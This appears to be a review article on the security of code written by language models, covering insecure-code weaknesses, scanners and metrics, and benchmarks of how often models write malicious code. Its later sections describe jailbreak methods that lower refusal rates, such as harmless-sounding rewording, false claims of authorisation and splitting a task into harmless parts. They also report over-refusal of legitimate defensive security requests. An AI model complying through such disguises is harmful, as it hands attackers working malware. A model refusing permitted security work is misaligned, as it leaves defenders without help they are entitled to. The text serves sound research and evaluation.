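# Security of code written by large language models: malicious requests and correction during generation

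## What makes generated code malicious, insecure or wrong?

Large language models are trained on large collections of text, including public source code, to predict how a text continues. They can write working software in most common programming languages from a request in plain English, and they write a growing share of the code that companies test and ship. This creates two security problems. Some people ask for software meant to do harm, and a model may supply it. Many more ask for something ordinary and get a program with a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

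### Writing code one token at a time

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a word, a bracket or part of a variable name. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario et al., 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software uses those probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a limit on time or length. The procedure for picking tokens is called decoding, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it more likely to pick an improbable one.

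Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ for the tokens of the answer. By the chain rule of probability, which *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) uses to describe the same loop, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The probability of each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written, so a changed comment or a stray remark in the request can shift the whole program. The generation loop never goes back to delete a token, and early choices tend to persist. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) notes that once a model has imported a package, it tends to use it. An unsafe library imported on line 1 can therefore determine what the model writes on line 40. Diffusion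 models, a minority of code models that *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) aims to improve, fill in many positions at once instead of writing strictly from left to right.

Training a model only to predict text does not teach it to refuse requests. Developers therefore train it further, so that it is much more likely to answer a request for ransomware with a refusal than with code. The model still computes these probabilities from the prompt, so a different prompt for the same ransomware can change how likely a refusal is. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model was trained to refuse.

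### Three ways to fail

Malicious code is code meant to harm a system or its users. The US standards agency NIST defines it as code intended to do something unauthorised that damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition depends on intent and authorisation, which often can't be determined from the code alone. For example, the same script that encrypts every file in a folder can protect a backup on its owner's computer or form the core of a ransomware attack on a stranger's.

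Insecure code has a legitimate purpose but contains a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The US non-profit MITRE maintains the standard catalogue of these weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives each type a number. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes weaknesses from vulnerabilities, although people often use the words interchangeably. A weakness is a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, which is a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit to do damage. The same line of insecure code may be harmless in a private script and serious on a public website.

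Generated code is wrong if it fails to compile, crashes when it runs, or runs without an error but returns the wrong answer.

Malicious, insecure and wrong code call for different remedies, which is the main reason to distinguish them. Refusal is the right response to a malicious request, where a well-made program is worse than a broken one, but refusing a harmless request only leaves the user without code. The categories also overlap, because malware written by a model can be as buggy as its other code.

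The gap between working code and secure code is easiest to see in a database lookup. Suppose a shop's website finds customers by surname. In Python, the lookup might be:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

For the surname Smith, this builds a complete command in SQL, the language of most databases, and the database returns the Smiths. Any test with an ordinary name passes, but a customer named O'Reilly gets an error. In SQL an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text, so the database takes the "O" as the surname and tries to interpret the rest as part of the command. An attacker can put their own SQL after the apostrophe, and the database may run it. This is called SQL injection. Its entry in MITRE's catalogue, *CWE-89*, lists consequences that include reading or deleting records and connecting as another user.

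The safe version is no longer than the unsafe one:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

Programmers call this a parameterised query. The question mark shows where the surname goes in a command that is already complete, and the program sends the surname separately. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, explains that the database can then always distinguish code from data, whatever the user typed. The remedy is old and simple, yet SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*.

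A clumsier repair is to strip apostrophes from whatever the customer types. MITRE points out that this might reduce the risk of injection but would record the wrong name, so a model that patches its code this way introduces a correctness problem while trying to fix a security one.

### Checking code by reading it and by running it

Static analysis checks code without running it. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) compares a static scanner to a human reviewer who reasons about the code as written. The simplest tools search for the names of functions known to be dangerous. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL are among the scanners that appear most often in research on generated code. Bandit parses a Python program into a tree and runs security checks on it, Semgrep matches patterns written as rules, and CodeQL stores the code in a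 database and can follow a value across functions, such as from a web form to a database command. None of these tools needs a finished program, and the guidelines recommend scanning small pieces before the larger whole exists, so static analysis is an obvious candidate for checking code while a model is still writing it.

A scanner can easily find the joined-string query above because the dangerous pattern is in the text. Missing checks are harder to find. *SPLASH* (2026) observes that when code doesn't check something it should, such as whether input is valid or the user has permission, there is often nothing for a rule to match.

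How often scanners miss insecure code depends on the tasks, and they can miss most of it. Lunghi and colleagues had three models write Python for SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks with its own security tests. Between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one of those tests, but the scanners Semgrep and Bandit flagged only 4% to 6% of the failures. Scanners also flag safe code. The designers of RiskyPy kept only tasks where a scanner had flagged a model's solution. On its 73 tasks, a language model acting as judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs safe.

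Dynamic analysis runs the program on chosen inputs and observes what it does, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can't damage anything outside. The result may be a pass or fail, or an execution trace, which records the lines that ran, the values they produced, the calls they made and any errors. Black and colleagues say this approach produces few false positives, if any. When a test shows the program returning the wrong customer, for example, the program has actually made that error.

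Nobody can test every input. The same guidelines call for tests that execute at least 80% of a program's statements, but note that very high coverage "guarantees little". In the surname lookup, one test with the name Smith executes both lines, for 100% coverage, but misses the weakness. A fuzzer, which generates huge numbers of test inputs, would probably do better because it can try special characters. But fuzzers mostly detect gross misbehaviour such as crashes, and an injection that returns a stranger's records need not cause a crash. Some flaws hardly show up at run time. For example, a simple text search is better than testing for finding a password written into the source code.

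### Where a developer can intervene

Anyone who wants safer code from a model can act at several points, from before the first token to after the last:

- **The prompt.** The developer rewords the request or adds instructions. PromSec, one of the methods that Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, put to the test, scans the code it gets back, repairs it, works out a better prompt from the repaired version and tries again.
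- **The model's weights**, the numbers that training adjusts. SafeCoder trains a model further on 465 security examples covering 23 CWE types, mixed with general instruction data.
- **The choice of each token.** In constrained decoding, the software removes tokens that would break a stated rule before it picks one.
- **The partial program.** A checker examines the code so far. If it finds a fault, the software deletes the latest part, a step called rollback, and the model writes that part again.
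- **The finished draft.** A tool, or the model itself, reviews the complete program and the model revises it. Coding agents, which are language models in a loop with tools for reading, editing and running files, can do this many times over.

The categories of methods overlap. PromSec changes the prompt based on a finished draft of the code. SVEN, another method in the audit by Tessa and colleagues, keeps the original weights unchanged and places a learned sequence of numbers before the prompt, which makes the model more likely to write secure code.

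The methods a developer can use depend on their access to the model. Black-box access provides only the model's text output, and is what customers usually have when they use a commercial model over the internet. White-box access adds the token probabilities or the internal values. Retraining and constrained decoding generally need white-box access, and so does SVEN. Rollback can work with black-box access. Lunghi and colleagues do this by interrupting the model, changing the text it receives and letting it resume.

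Checking code while the model is still writing it can catch a mistake before 50 more lines depend on it, but partial code often can't run yet and may look faulty only because the next line is missing. Every kind of check can run on a finished draft, but by then fixing a mistake may mean rewriting most of the code.

### Keeping score

Studies of malicious requests usually report a refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines, and an attack success rate, the share that yield harmful output by the study's own criterion. The two rates need not add up to 100%. If a model declines 60 of 100 requests, writes harmful code for 25 and produces useless fragments for the other 15, its refusal rate is 60% and its attack success rate is 25%. Some studies count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success and others require code that runs, so attack success rates from different studies are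 often not comparable.

For harmless requests, the basic measure is whether the program passes its functional tests. A study can report the share of tests passed or, more strictly, the share of tasks whose program passes every test. The stricter measure is usually called pass@1 when the model gets one attempt per task. A program that passes nine out of ten tests scores 90% on the first measure and 0% on pass@1.

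Security needs its own measure, but that measure can mislead when used alone, because a program that does nothing has very few weaknesses. Lunghi and colleagues ran into this problem when they rebuilt PromSec and applied it to Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, one of the smaller models, on RiskyPy. The share of programs judged safe rose from 47.9% to 68.5%, while the share that worked fell from 72.6% to 1.4%.

The functional-and-secure rate closes that loophole by counting only programs that pass both checks. For *N* tasks with one program each, let *F*ᵢ be 1 if program *i* passes the functional tests and 0 if it fails, and let *S*ᵢ be the same for the security check. Then:

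$$\text{functional-and-secure rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i\,S_i$$

*SEEK* (2026) calls this SecurePass@1. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for several attempts, which counts a task if at least one attempt is both functional and secure. Extra attempts can raise this score but never lower it, so a comparison is fair only when every method gets the same number of attempts. The paper also warns against averaging the functionality and security scores, because a good average can hide a very poor result on one of them.

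How secure the code from published methods appears depends on how it is measured. Tessa and colleagues re-tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec and found that static scanners overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the outputs labelled secure did not work. They count a program only if two scanners, a language-model judge and the executable tests all approve it, so a single false alarm can exclude a good program. This strictness presumably accounts for some of the gap between their results and the scanners', but not for the programs that did not work.

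Using the same checker to guide a model and grade its code can hide weaknesses. Suppose a scanner flags the query built by joining strings, and the model moves the string-joining into a helper function. MITRE notes that scanners may miss custom functions that call SQL indirectly, so the warning could disappear while the weakness remains. A score based on warnings would then improve. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

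Lunghi and colleagues measured the size of the effect on RiskyPy by scoring the same programs twice. They made twelve comparisons, testing four scanner-guided methods against unguided generation on three models. When they counted programs that worked and drew no scanner warnings, all twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, of 12 to 48 percentage points. When a language-model judge decided which programs were secure, only two gains were significant, and the share of programs that were both functional and secure fell in seven comparisons, though not significantly. The judge is imperfect. Two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 33, and the judge matched them on about 85% of those. However, the judge did not supply the warnings that guided the methods, so it provides the independent check that the comparison needs.

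Functional tests have the same problem. A model that receives a test's expected answers can write code that does nothing useful except return them. Even when the model doesn't receive the answers, a short test suite can overstate how well the code works. Lin and colleagues cite HumanEval+, which added many tests to a popular set of programming tasks and showed that programs that had passed the original tests could still fail on unusual inputs. A credible score therefore requires held-out tests, which are not available to the model or the feedback method and are not in the model's training data. When a benchmark has been public for years, it is hard for outsiders to rule out that the training data included it.

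## How often do models write malicious code when asked plainly?

A plain request openly asks for malicious software, such as ransomware or a password stealer, with no cover story or jailbreak. In a 2024 test that included 80 such requests, models refused about 60% on average, and most models refused between 70% and 90%. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the safeguards on one model stopped every offensive hacking task in a test with no attempts at evasion. The two tests differ so much that comparing their results is a poor way to measure progress.

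Researchers get numbers like these by sending a model a set of malicious requests and labeling each answer. The results depend heavily on which requests they choose and how they label the answers.

### The first benchmarks

Meta's *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) was one of the earliest attempts to measure this. Half of it measures how often a model suggests insecure code, and the other half how often a model complies with requests to help carry out a cyberattack. Meta ran both halves on its own Llama 2 and Code Llama models and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The cyberattack half contains 1,000 prompts, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts. It has 100 prompts for each of ten categories from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. These categories include gaining extra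 privileges on a computer and copying data out of a network.

To build *RMCBench*, a benchmark for malicious code, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share source code, for popular malware repositories and found 392. ChatGPT-3.5 summarised what the code did, and two of the researchers corrected the summaries and turned them into requests. The benchmark has 473 prompts covering 11 types of malicious code, including spyware, ransomware and phishing. Chen and colleagues sent every prompt to 11 models released between 2022 and 2024.

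In the text-to-code tasks, the model gets a request in English and has to write the program. Of the 282 prompts for these tasks, 80 contain an explicit malicious keyword, 102 describe what the code should do without using such a word, and 100 combine a description with a jailbreak template. In the code-to-code tasks, the model gets malware and has to fill in a missing part (100 prompts) or translate it into another programming language (91 prompts). The table gives refusal rates for six of the models and the average for all 11.

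| Model | Malicious keyword | Description only | Description with jailbreak | Completion | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 88.75% | 69.61% | 52.00% | 28.00% | 9.89% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 78.75% | 18.63% | 55.00% | 7.00% | 1.10% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 75.00% | 35.29% | 56.00% | 13.00% | 4.40% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 70.00% | 22.55% | 4.00% | 4.00% | 0.00% |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.25% | 1.96% | 5.00% | 6.00% | 1.10% |
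| Tulu 2 13B | 6.25% | 3.92% | 3.00% | 1.00% | 1.10% |
| Average of all 11 | 60.80% | 28.43% | 36.18% | 15.36% | 7.29% |

The paper's average refusal rates are 40.36% for text-to-code and 11.52% for code-to-code. The 40.36% covers plain requests, reworded ones and jailbreaks together, though it is often quoted simply as the rate at which models refuse malicious requests. For requests with a malicious keyword, the average is 60.80%.

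Even that average describes none of the models well, because eight of the 11 refused between 70% and 89% of the keyword requests, while the other three (Zephyr, Vicuna and Tulu 2) refused between 6% and 24%. Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2, so the gap between their refusal rates (6.25% and 88.75%, respectively) must come mainly from how each was trained after the base model was finished.

Surprisingly, adding a jailbreak template to a description raised the average refusal rate from 28.43% to 36.18%. The templates came from a website that collected them mainly for ChatGPT, and they worked very well on ChatGPT-3.5. But six of the 11 models refused more often with a template, perhaps because a well-known jailbreak is a sign of bad intent.

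All of these rates are out of date. The newest model tested dates from 2024, and Chen and colleagues excluded models with more than 20 billion parameters, except for the two ChatGPT models. The rates still have some practical relevance because anyone who downloaded Vicuna or Tulu 2 can keep using it.

### Why models refused less often when the request contained code

ChatGPT-4 refused 53.90% of the text-to-code prompts and 8.90% of the code-to-code prompts. All 11 models refused a smaller share of the code-to-code prompts, probably for several reasons.

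One explanation for the lower refusal rate on code-to-code tasks is that the instruction sounds harmless. A translation prompt asks for a program in another language, and only the attached code is malicious. Removing malicious keywords from the English requests had already cut the average refusal rate by more than half. It is therefore probably fairer to compare code-to-code with the 28.43% refusal rate for descriptions without those keywords, which leaves a gap of 17 percentage points instead of 29.

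Training data is another likely cause. Chen and colleagues point out that refusal training datasets consist almost entirely of natural language, so models are trained little on recognising malicious source code. Refusal rates across programming languages loosely fit this explanation. Models refused 15.82% of the time for malware in Python, 4.33% for Go and never for Bash. Chen and colleagues suggest that models understand Python better because they have seen more of it. However, the benchmark has only 91 malware samples across nine languages, so some languages must have very few samples.

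Chen and colleagues also propose that working out what code does distracts a model from safety, and that longer inputs make this worse. Their evidence doesn't support the second claim. For completion tasks, they report what they describe as refusal rates within each length range: 65.68% for inputs under 500 tokens, 24.26% for 500 to 1,000, and falling to zero as inputs get longer. But these figures add up to 100%, as do those for translation, so they appear to show how the refusals were distributed across lengths. If most of the prompts were short, most of the refusals would be too, even if length had no effect.

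A model that completes or translates malware also gives less help than one that writes ransomware from a one-sentence request. In most completion prompts the missing part averaged 3.8 lines, and Chen and colleagues counted any completion as harmful, even if the added lines were harmless on their own. Someone who asks for a translation already has the malware in another language.

### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

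If a model writes a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, the user can run it. If the model only explains how keyloggers work, the user still has to apply that information, which students and defenders also need. Collections of malicious prompts often mix requests for code with requests for explanations, so the overall refusal rate doesn't show which kind a model refuses more often.

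Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, tried to separate requests for code from requests for information. They had five language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, independently label 3,133 prompts from four public collections, including all of RMCBench. Each model answered CODE if the prompt asked for working software, or KNOWLEDGE if it asked for information in ordinary language. The label depended on the form of the requested output, so a request to develop a plan for stealing data counted as knowledge. A label needed the agreement of at least three of the five models, and every prompt met that threshold.

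This produced 1,618 code requests and 1,515 knowledge requests. A final check for length and quality left 1,554 code requests, which make up the bank. A set of 388 knowledge requests serves as a comparison.

To measure how well the five models agreed, Young and Moody used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the proportion of pairs of labels that match, averaged over all prompts, and $\bar P_e$ is the proportion that would match if the models assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.876, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.862 to 0.888. Since the labels split roughly evenly, this means any two of the models agreed about 94% of the time. The calculation excludes 645 prompts for which at least one model failed to return a usable label.

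Agreement was lower for CySecBench (kappa 0.775), the largest source, where requests for code were harder to distinguish from requests for knowledge. It has 12,662 prompts generated by a language model. Young and Moody first kept only the 1,820 prompts with phrases such as "write" or "create a script", but the five models still classed 1,125 of those as requests for knowledge. A keyword filter is therefore a poor way to find requests for code, and a study that relied on one would mostly measure how models respond to requests for knowledge.

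The bank has two limits for measuring refusal rates. No human labelled a sample, so the five models could share a mistake that kappa would not reveal. The bank also includes all 473 RMCBench prompts, 100 of which use jailbreak templates. Although it separates code from knowledge, a refusal rate for the whole bank would mix plain requests with disguised ones.

Models do seem to treat requests for knowledge and requests for code differently. In their review, Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all the knowledge requests but far fewer of the code requests. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. A security-minded designer would want models to refuse more of the code requests than the knowledge requests. Some of the gap may come from subject matter, though. The knowledge requests all came from AdvBench, a general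 collection that also covers weapons, fraud and disinformation, and developers may have trained their models more heavily to refuse requests on those topics.

### Faults in the prompt collections

The thirteen collections in the review appeared between July 2023 and October 2025, and their reported refusal rates vary widely. Models with safety training refused nearly 100% of AdvBench's plain requests. On MalwareBench, 29 models refused an average of 60.93% of plain requests. CIRCLE's prompts ask a model to write and run code that uses up a computer's processor, memory or disk; OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of them and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. These rates can't be compared directly because the collections differ in what they ask for, which models they tested and how they scored the answers.

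Young and Moody trace much of the problem to how the prompt collections are composed. One collection consists of requests written by hand, another of paraphrases from a language model, and a third of each request repeated under eleven jailbreaks. Few come with a clear breakdown of how many prompts are of each kind. The collections also categorize malware differently, so the reviewers had to build their own list of 22 categories to compare coverage. By that list, the collections have plenty of prompts about trojans, spyware and ransomware but very few about firmware or supply-chain attacks, where the attacker tampers with a component that other software depends on. Ten of the thirteen collections test only single messages, although people usually work with a coding assistant over many turns.

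The review also found that none of the thirteen reports an agreement statistic such as Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels, so readers can't tell how often two careful people would disagree about whether an answer was a refusal.

Some of the review's other criticisms are overstated. It states that no collection reports agreement with human labels that could be used to calibrate an automatic judge, but it also describes how three experts labelled 300 answers for MalwareBench, and Chen and colleagues checked 269 by hand for RMCBench. It states that every collection is open to anyone, yet notes that MOCHA's test prompts are behind an access gate. The reviewers present their own prompt bank as an example of better practice, a conflict of interest they disclose.

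### From an answer to working malware

Even when a model doesn't refuse, its answer may be useless to an attacker because it contains only advice, a harmless program that resembles what the attacker wanted, or malware that doesn't work.

Chen and colleagues labeled each answer as a refusal, harmful, or unclear. "Harmful" included instructions for writing malware as well as the malware itself, and "unclear" covered meaningless or off-topic answers. They never ran the code, and with 5,203 answers to label, they used ChatGPT-4 to do it.

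The researchers checked 269 answers by hand and counted 60 refusals, 171 harmful answers and 38 unclear ones. ChatGPT-4 classified 65 of the same answers as refusals, 195 as harmful and 9 as unclear. The two agreed on 237 answers, or 88%, although the paper gives a weighted accuracy of 96.2%.

RMCBench's refusal rates are more trustworthy than its rates of harmful output, because ChatGPT-4's errors as a judge didn't cancel out. It labelled 27 unclear answers as harmful, mostly fragments of malicious code that the researchers considered meaningless, but only three harmful answers as refusals. The share of harmful answers therefore rose from 64% to 72%, while the share of refusals rose only from 22% to 24%.

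Other judges would have given different results. Young and Moody report that MalwareBench compared three models with its human experts, and that GPT-4o agreed with the experts on about 80% of answers, Llama 3.3 70B on 69% and GPT-4o-mini on 67%. These judges had to rate the quality of the malicious code on a four-level scale as well as spot refusals. Reducing the scale to two halves raised GPT-4o's agreement to about 90%. A simpler question gives more reliable answers, but asking whether a model refused is simple partly because it ignores whether the code works.

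JAWS-Bench, which tests coding agents, runs the code they write in response to the 182 RMCBench prompts that have no jailbreak template. Agents accepted 61% of these requests on average, but only 27% of the requests produced a program that ran from start to finish, less than half of what a refusal test would count as compliance. Even 27% is an upper limit on working malware, since a program can run without errors and still fail to do what was asked, such as steal data.

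RedCode, another collection in the review, submits generated malware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. This is more objective than asking a language model to judge the code, but malware that the antivirus products fail to recognise would count as a failure by the model, even though that is the best outcome for an attacker.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

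The figures for current commercial models come from the companies that sell them. For Anthropic's strongest models, the figures depend on which version the company tested. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity safeguards, including classifiers, separate programs that block risky exchanges. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to organisations Anthropic has approved. A malicious request to Fable can therefore fail because the model declines it or a classifier stops it.

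The 100% figure is for an earlier version, Fable 5. In June, SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reported Anthropic's announcement that the safeguards had blocked all the offensive cyber tasks in tests that made no specific attempt to evade them. This is good evidence that a plain request to Fable 5 would have failed. The tests don't show what the model would have done without a classifier, and a user who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave such filters out.

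Results for Mythos better reflect the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a section on malicious use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its summary states that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests "at rates comparable to recent Claude models" while still helping with legitimate security work. This statement compares the models without giving the refusal rate itself. For single harmful requests of all kinds, not only coding, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to every conversation, so a refusal rate measured there may not apply to software that others build on the model.

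A model that refuses more malicious requests may also refuse more legitimate ones. A test made up only of malicious requests can't detect this, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. In tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, a model from June 2026, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an extreme case reported by the testing company Vals AI, in which Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in Vals AI's benchmarks. Those questions measure ability and aren't attempts to get malware.

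Fable 5 also makes a refusal harder to define, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes answers in its place. The same article reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, in another company's tests. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included these substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Anyone measuring refusals of malicious requests faces the same choice, because Opus 4.8 could still answer a request that Fable's safeguards stop.

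## Why do reworded requests get malicious code that plain ones do not?

A model learns to refuse from examples of harmful requests, and it has to generalise to requests it hasn't seen. A reworded request may ask for the same program but look little like those examples. Users usually reword a request in one of four ways: they describe what the malware does without naming it, claim a legitimate reason for wanting it, split the job into parts that look harmless, or give a bland instruction and leave the evidence of intent in the surrounding files. Refusals fail for different reasons in each case, and sometimes the model has too little information to refuse correctly.

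### How much rewording lowers the refusal rate

*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of rewording with a benchmark, MalwareBench. Experts wrote 320 requests for malicious code in 29 categories. The researchers rewrote each request with 11 published jailbreak methods, which gave 3,520 prompts, and tested 29 models. They report that the average refusal rate fell from 60.93% for the original requests to 39.92% for the rewritten ones.

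The true drop in refusals may be smaller than reported. The paper's detailed results average 49.65% for the rewritten requests, which would make the drop about 11 percentage points instead of 21. The refusal rate also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. Three language models labelled the same answers, and GPT-4o-mini counted 63.20% of them as refusals, GPT-4o 45.05% and Llama 3.3 70B 40.68%. The gap between the highest and lowest of these rates is larger than the drop attributed to the jailbreaks. Some of the answers counted as refusals probably weren't refusals. CodeGen, a tiny model, mostly produced irrelevant text, yet GPT-4o-mini labelled 81% of its answers as refusals and Llama 3.3 labelled 40%.

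Comparing the methods with each other is safer, because the same judges scored all of them. The table shows results for six of the 11 methods, averaged over models and judges. For comparison, the 12 models with published results on the original requests refused 61.12% of those requests.

| Type of rewriting | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Harmless-sounding wording | 31.92% |
| Translation into a less common language | 48.10% |
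| Persuasive justification | 48.93% |
| Fictional scenario | 51.13% |
| Examples of a model complying | 71.79% |
| Cipher | 72.97% |

The simplest change worked best. Ciphers and examples of compliance were less effective than plain requests, perhaps because they are themselves signs of bad intent, like the well-known jailbreak templates in RMCBench.

The averages don't show how much models differ. When one method disguised the spelling of requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 98.75% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 18.02%. A model that resists one kind of disguise may have learned something specific to that disguise.

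### Describing the program instead of naming it

If a request doesn't contain a word like "ransomware", the model has to infer the purpose from a description of what the program does. Most of the individual operations, such as reading files or opening network connections, also occur in legitimate software. A model trained mainly on requests that name the malware may not have learned which combinations of operations are suspicious.

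In MalwareBench, models refused 71.44% of the rewritten requests for denial-of-service tools, which overload a server, but only 37.82% of those for information theft. Li and colleagues suggest that training data or providers' filters cover some categories better than others. Requests for information theft may also be harder to recognize as malicious, because backup and monitoring tools also collect data and send it elsewhere, while few ordinary programs flood a server.

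JAWS-Bench provides the most direct comparison of wording. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran seven models inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on RMCBench's 80 prompts with malicious keywords (explicit) and 102 without them (implicit). The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of requests for which a language-model judge classified the resulting files as harmful.

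| Model | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.50% | 84.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.75% | 92.16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.00% | 80.39% |
| Mistral Large | 57.50% | 91.18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.25% | 71.57% |
| o1 | 18.75% | 26.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.00% | 49.02% |

The implicit prompts succeeded more often on every model. The paper gives two implicit success rates for o1, 26.47% and 64.71%, but only 26.47% is consistent with its averages.

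These figures don't isolate the effect of wording, because the two sets of prompts aren't matched pairs. The 102 implicit prompts may ask for milder or easier programs. The gap also depended on the agent software. When Saha and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in another agent, SWE-agent, the rate rose only from 28.75% to 33.33%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

MalwareBench avoids the matching problem, since the harmless-sounding versions come from the same 320 requests. But rewording can remove a request's malicious purpose as well as its suspicious words. In one of the paper's examples, the reworded request leaves out that the program will send people to malicious websites. A network administrator could have a good reason to make that request, so a model that answers it hasn't necessarily failed to detect malice.

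Models also refuse detailed requests more often than rough ones, so whether a request names the malware does not fully explain whether it is refused. Among MalwareBench's original requests, the 12 models refused 66.70% of those that described specific features, but only 47.49% of those that asked for a general type of malware, such as a trojan. Detail can evidently give a model more signs of harm, even when a rough request already names the malware.

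### Claiming a legitimate purpose

Security professionals analyse malware and attack their own systems, so a user who claims to be one could be telling the truth, but the model usually has no way to check. The claim should lower suspicion only if honest users make it more often than attackers do, and attackers can copy any wording that works.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a general survey of jailbreaks, attributes the success of persuasive framing to models' tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. MalwareBench's results partly support this. Persuasive justifications lowered the refusal rate to 48.93%, but harmless-sounding wording with no justification lowered it much further.

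In real security work, claiming permission seems to have had the opposite effect. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the competition, a defensive role or some other sign of authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When a request also contained attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", the refusal rate was 50.0%.

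Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when a task looked risky, which would produce the same pattern. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the claims and tried again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This drop may overstate the effect of removing the claims, because they describe rewording only the prompts that the models had refused. Models' answers vary between attempts, so retrying only refused prompts could lower the refusal rate by chance but could not raise it.

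Still, a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), adding unverifiable claims of authority to harmless prompts increased refusals in four small open-weight models. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, which is hard to explain if the models were judging how believable the claim was.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks contain false ones. If so, training has covered requests that claim permission, but some models learned the wrong lesson from it. Such a model refuses a request with a short, honest explanation but may comply when the explanation is false, longer and more persuasive.

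### Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

Someone can also split a harmful project into smaller tasks without mentioning the project. To refuse, the model would have to infer the project's aim from a single task, or remember the earlier tasks and recognize their combined purpose. Refusal training and testing often involve one request at a time, so they may never cover this case.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested seven agents on 253 harmful tasks, including data theft, financial crime and falsifying records. Only a small part of the benchmark concerns code. Six of the agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when given each one whole. When each task was split into about six separate requests, these agents refused at least one request in only 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks. The share of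 tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%.

The refusal rates are striking because splitting a task gave the agents more chances to refuse it, since refusing one part counted as refusing the whole task. But the researchers cleared the conversation after every part, so an agent saw only one part at a time. Three models designed to detect harmful requests also judged the parts individually and rated about 97% of them harmless. An agent that sees only one of those parts has little reason to refuse it, and an agent that did refuse such requests would also refuse much ordinary office work.

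*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies what happens in software development when the model can remember. It contains 199 sequences of three routine-looking work tickets. The code for each ticket looks reasonable, but the three together leave an exploitable weakness that someone has planted on purpose. A script then attacks the finished application to check that the weakness is real.

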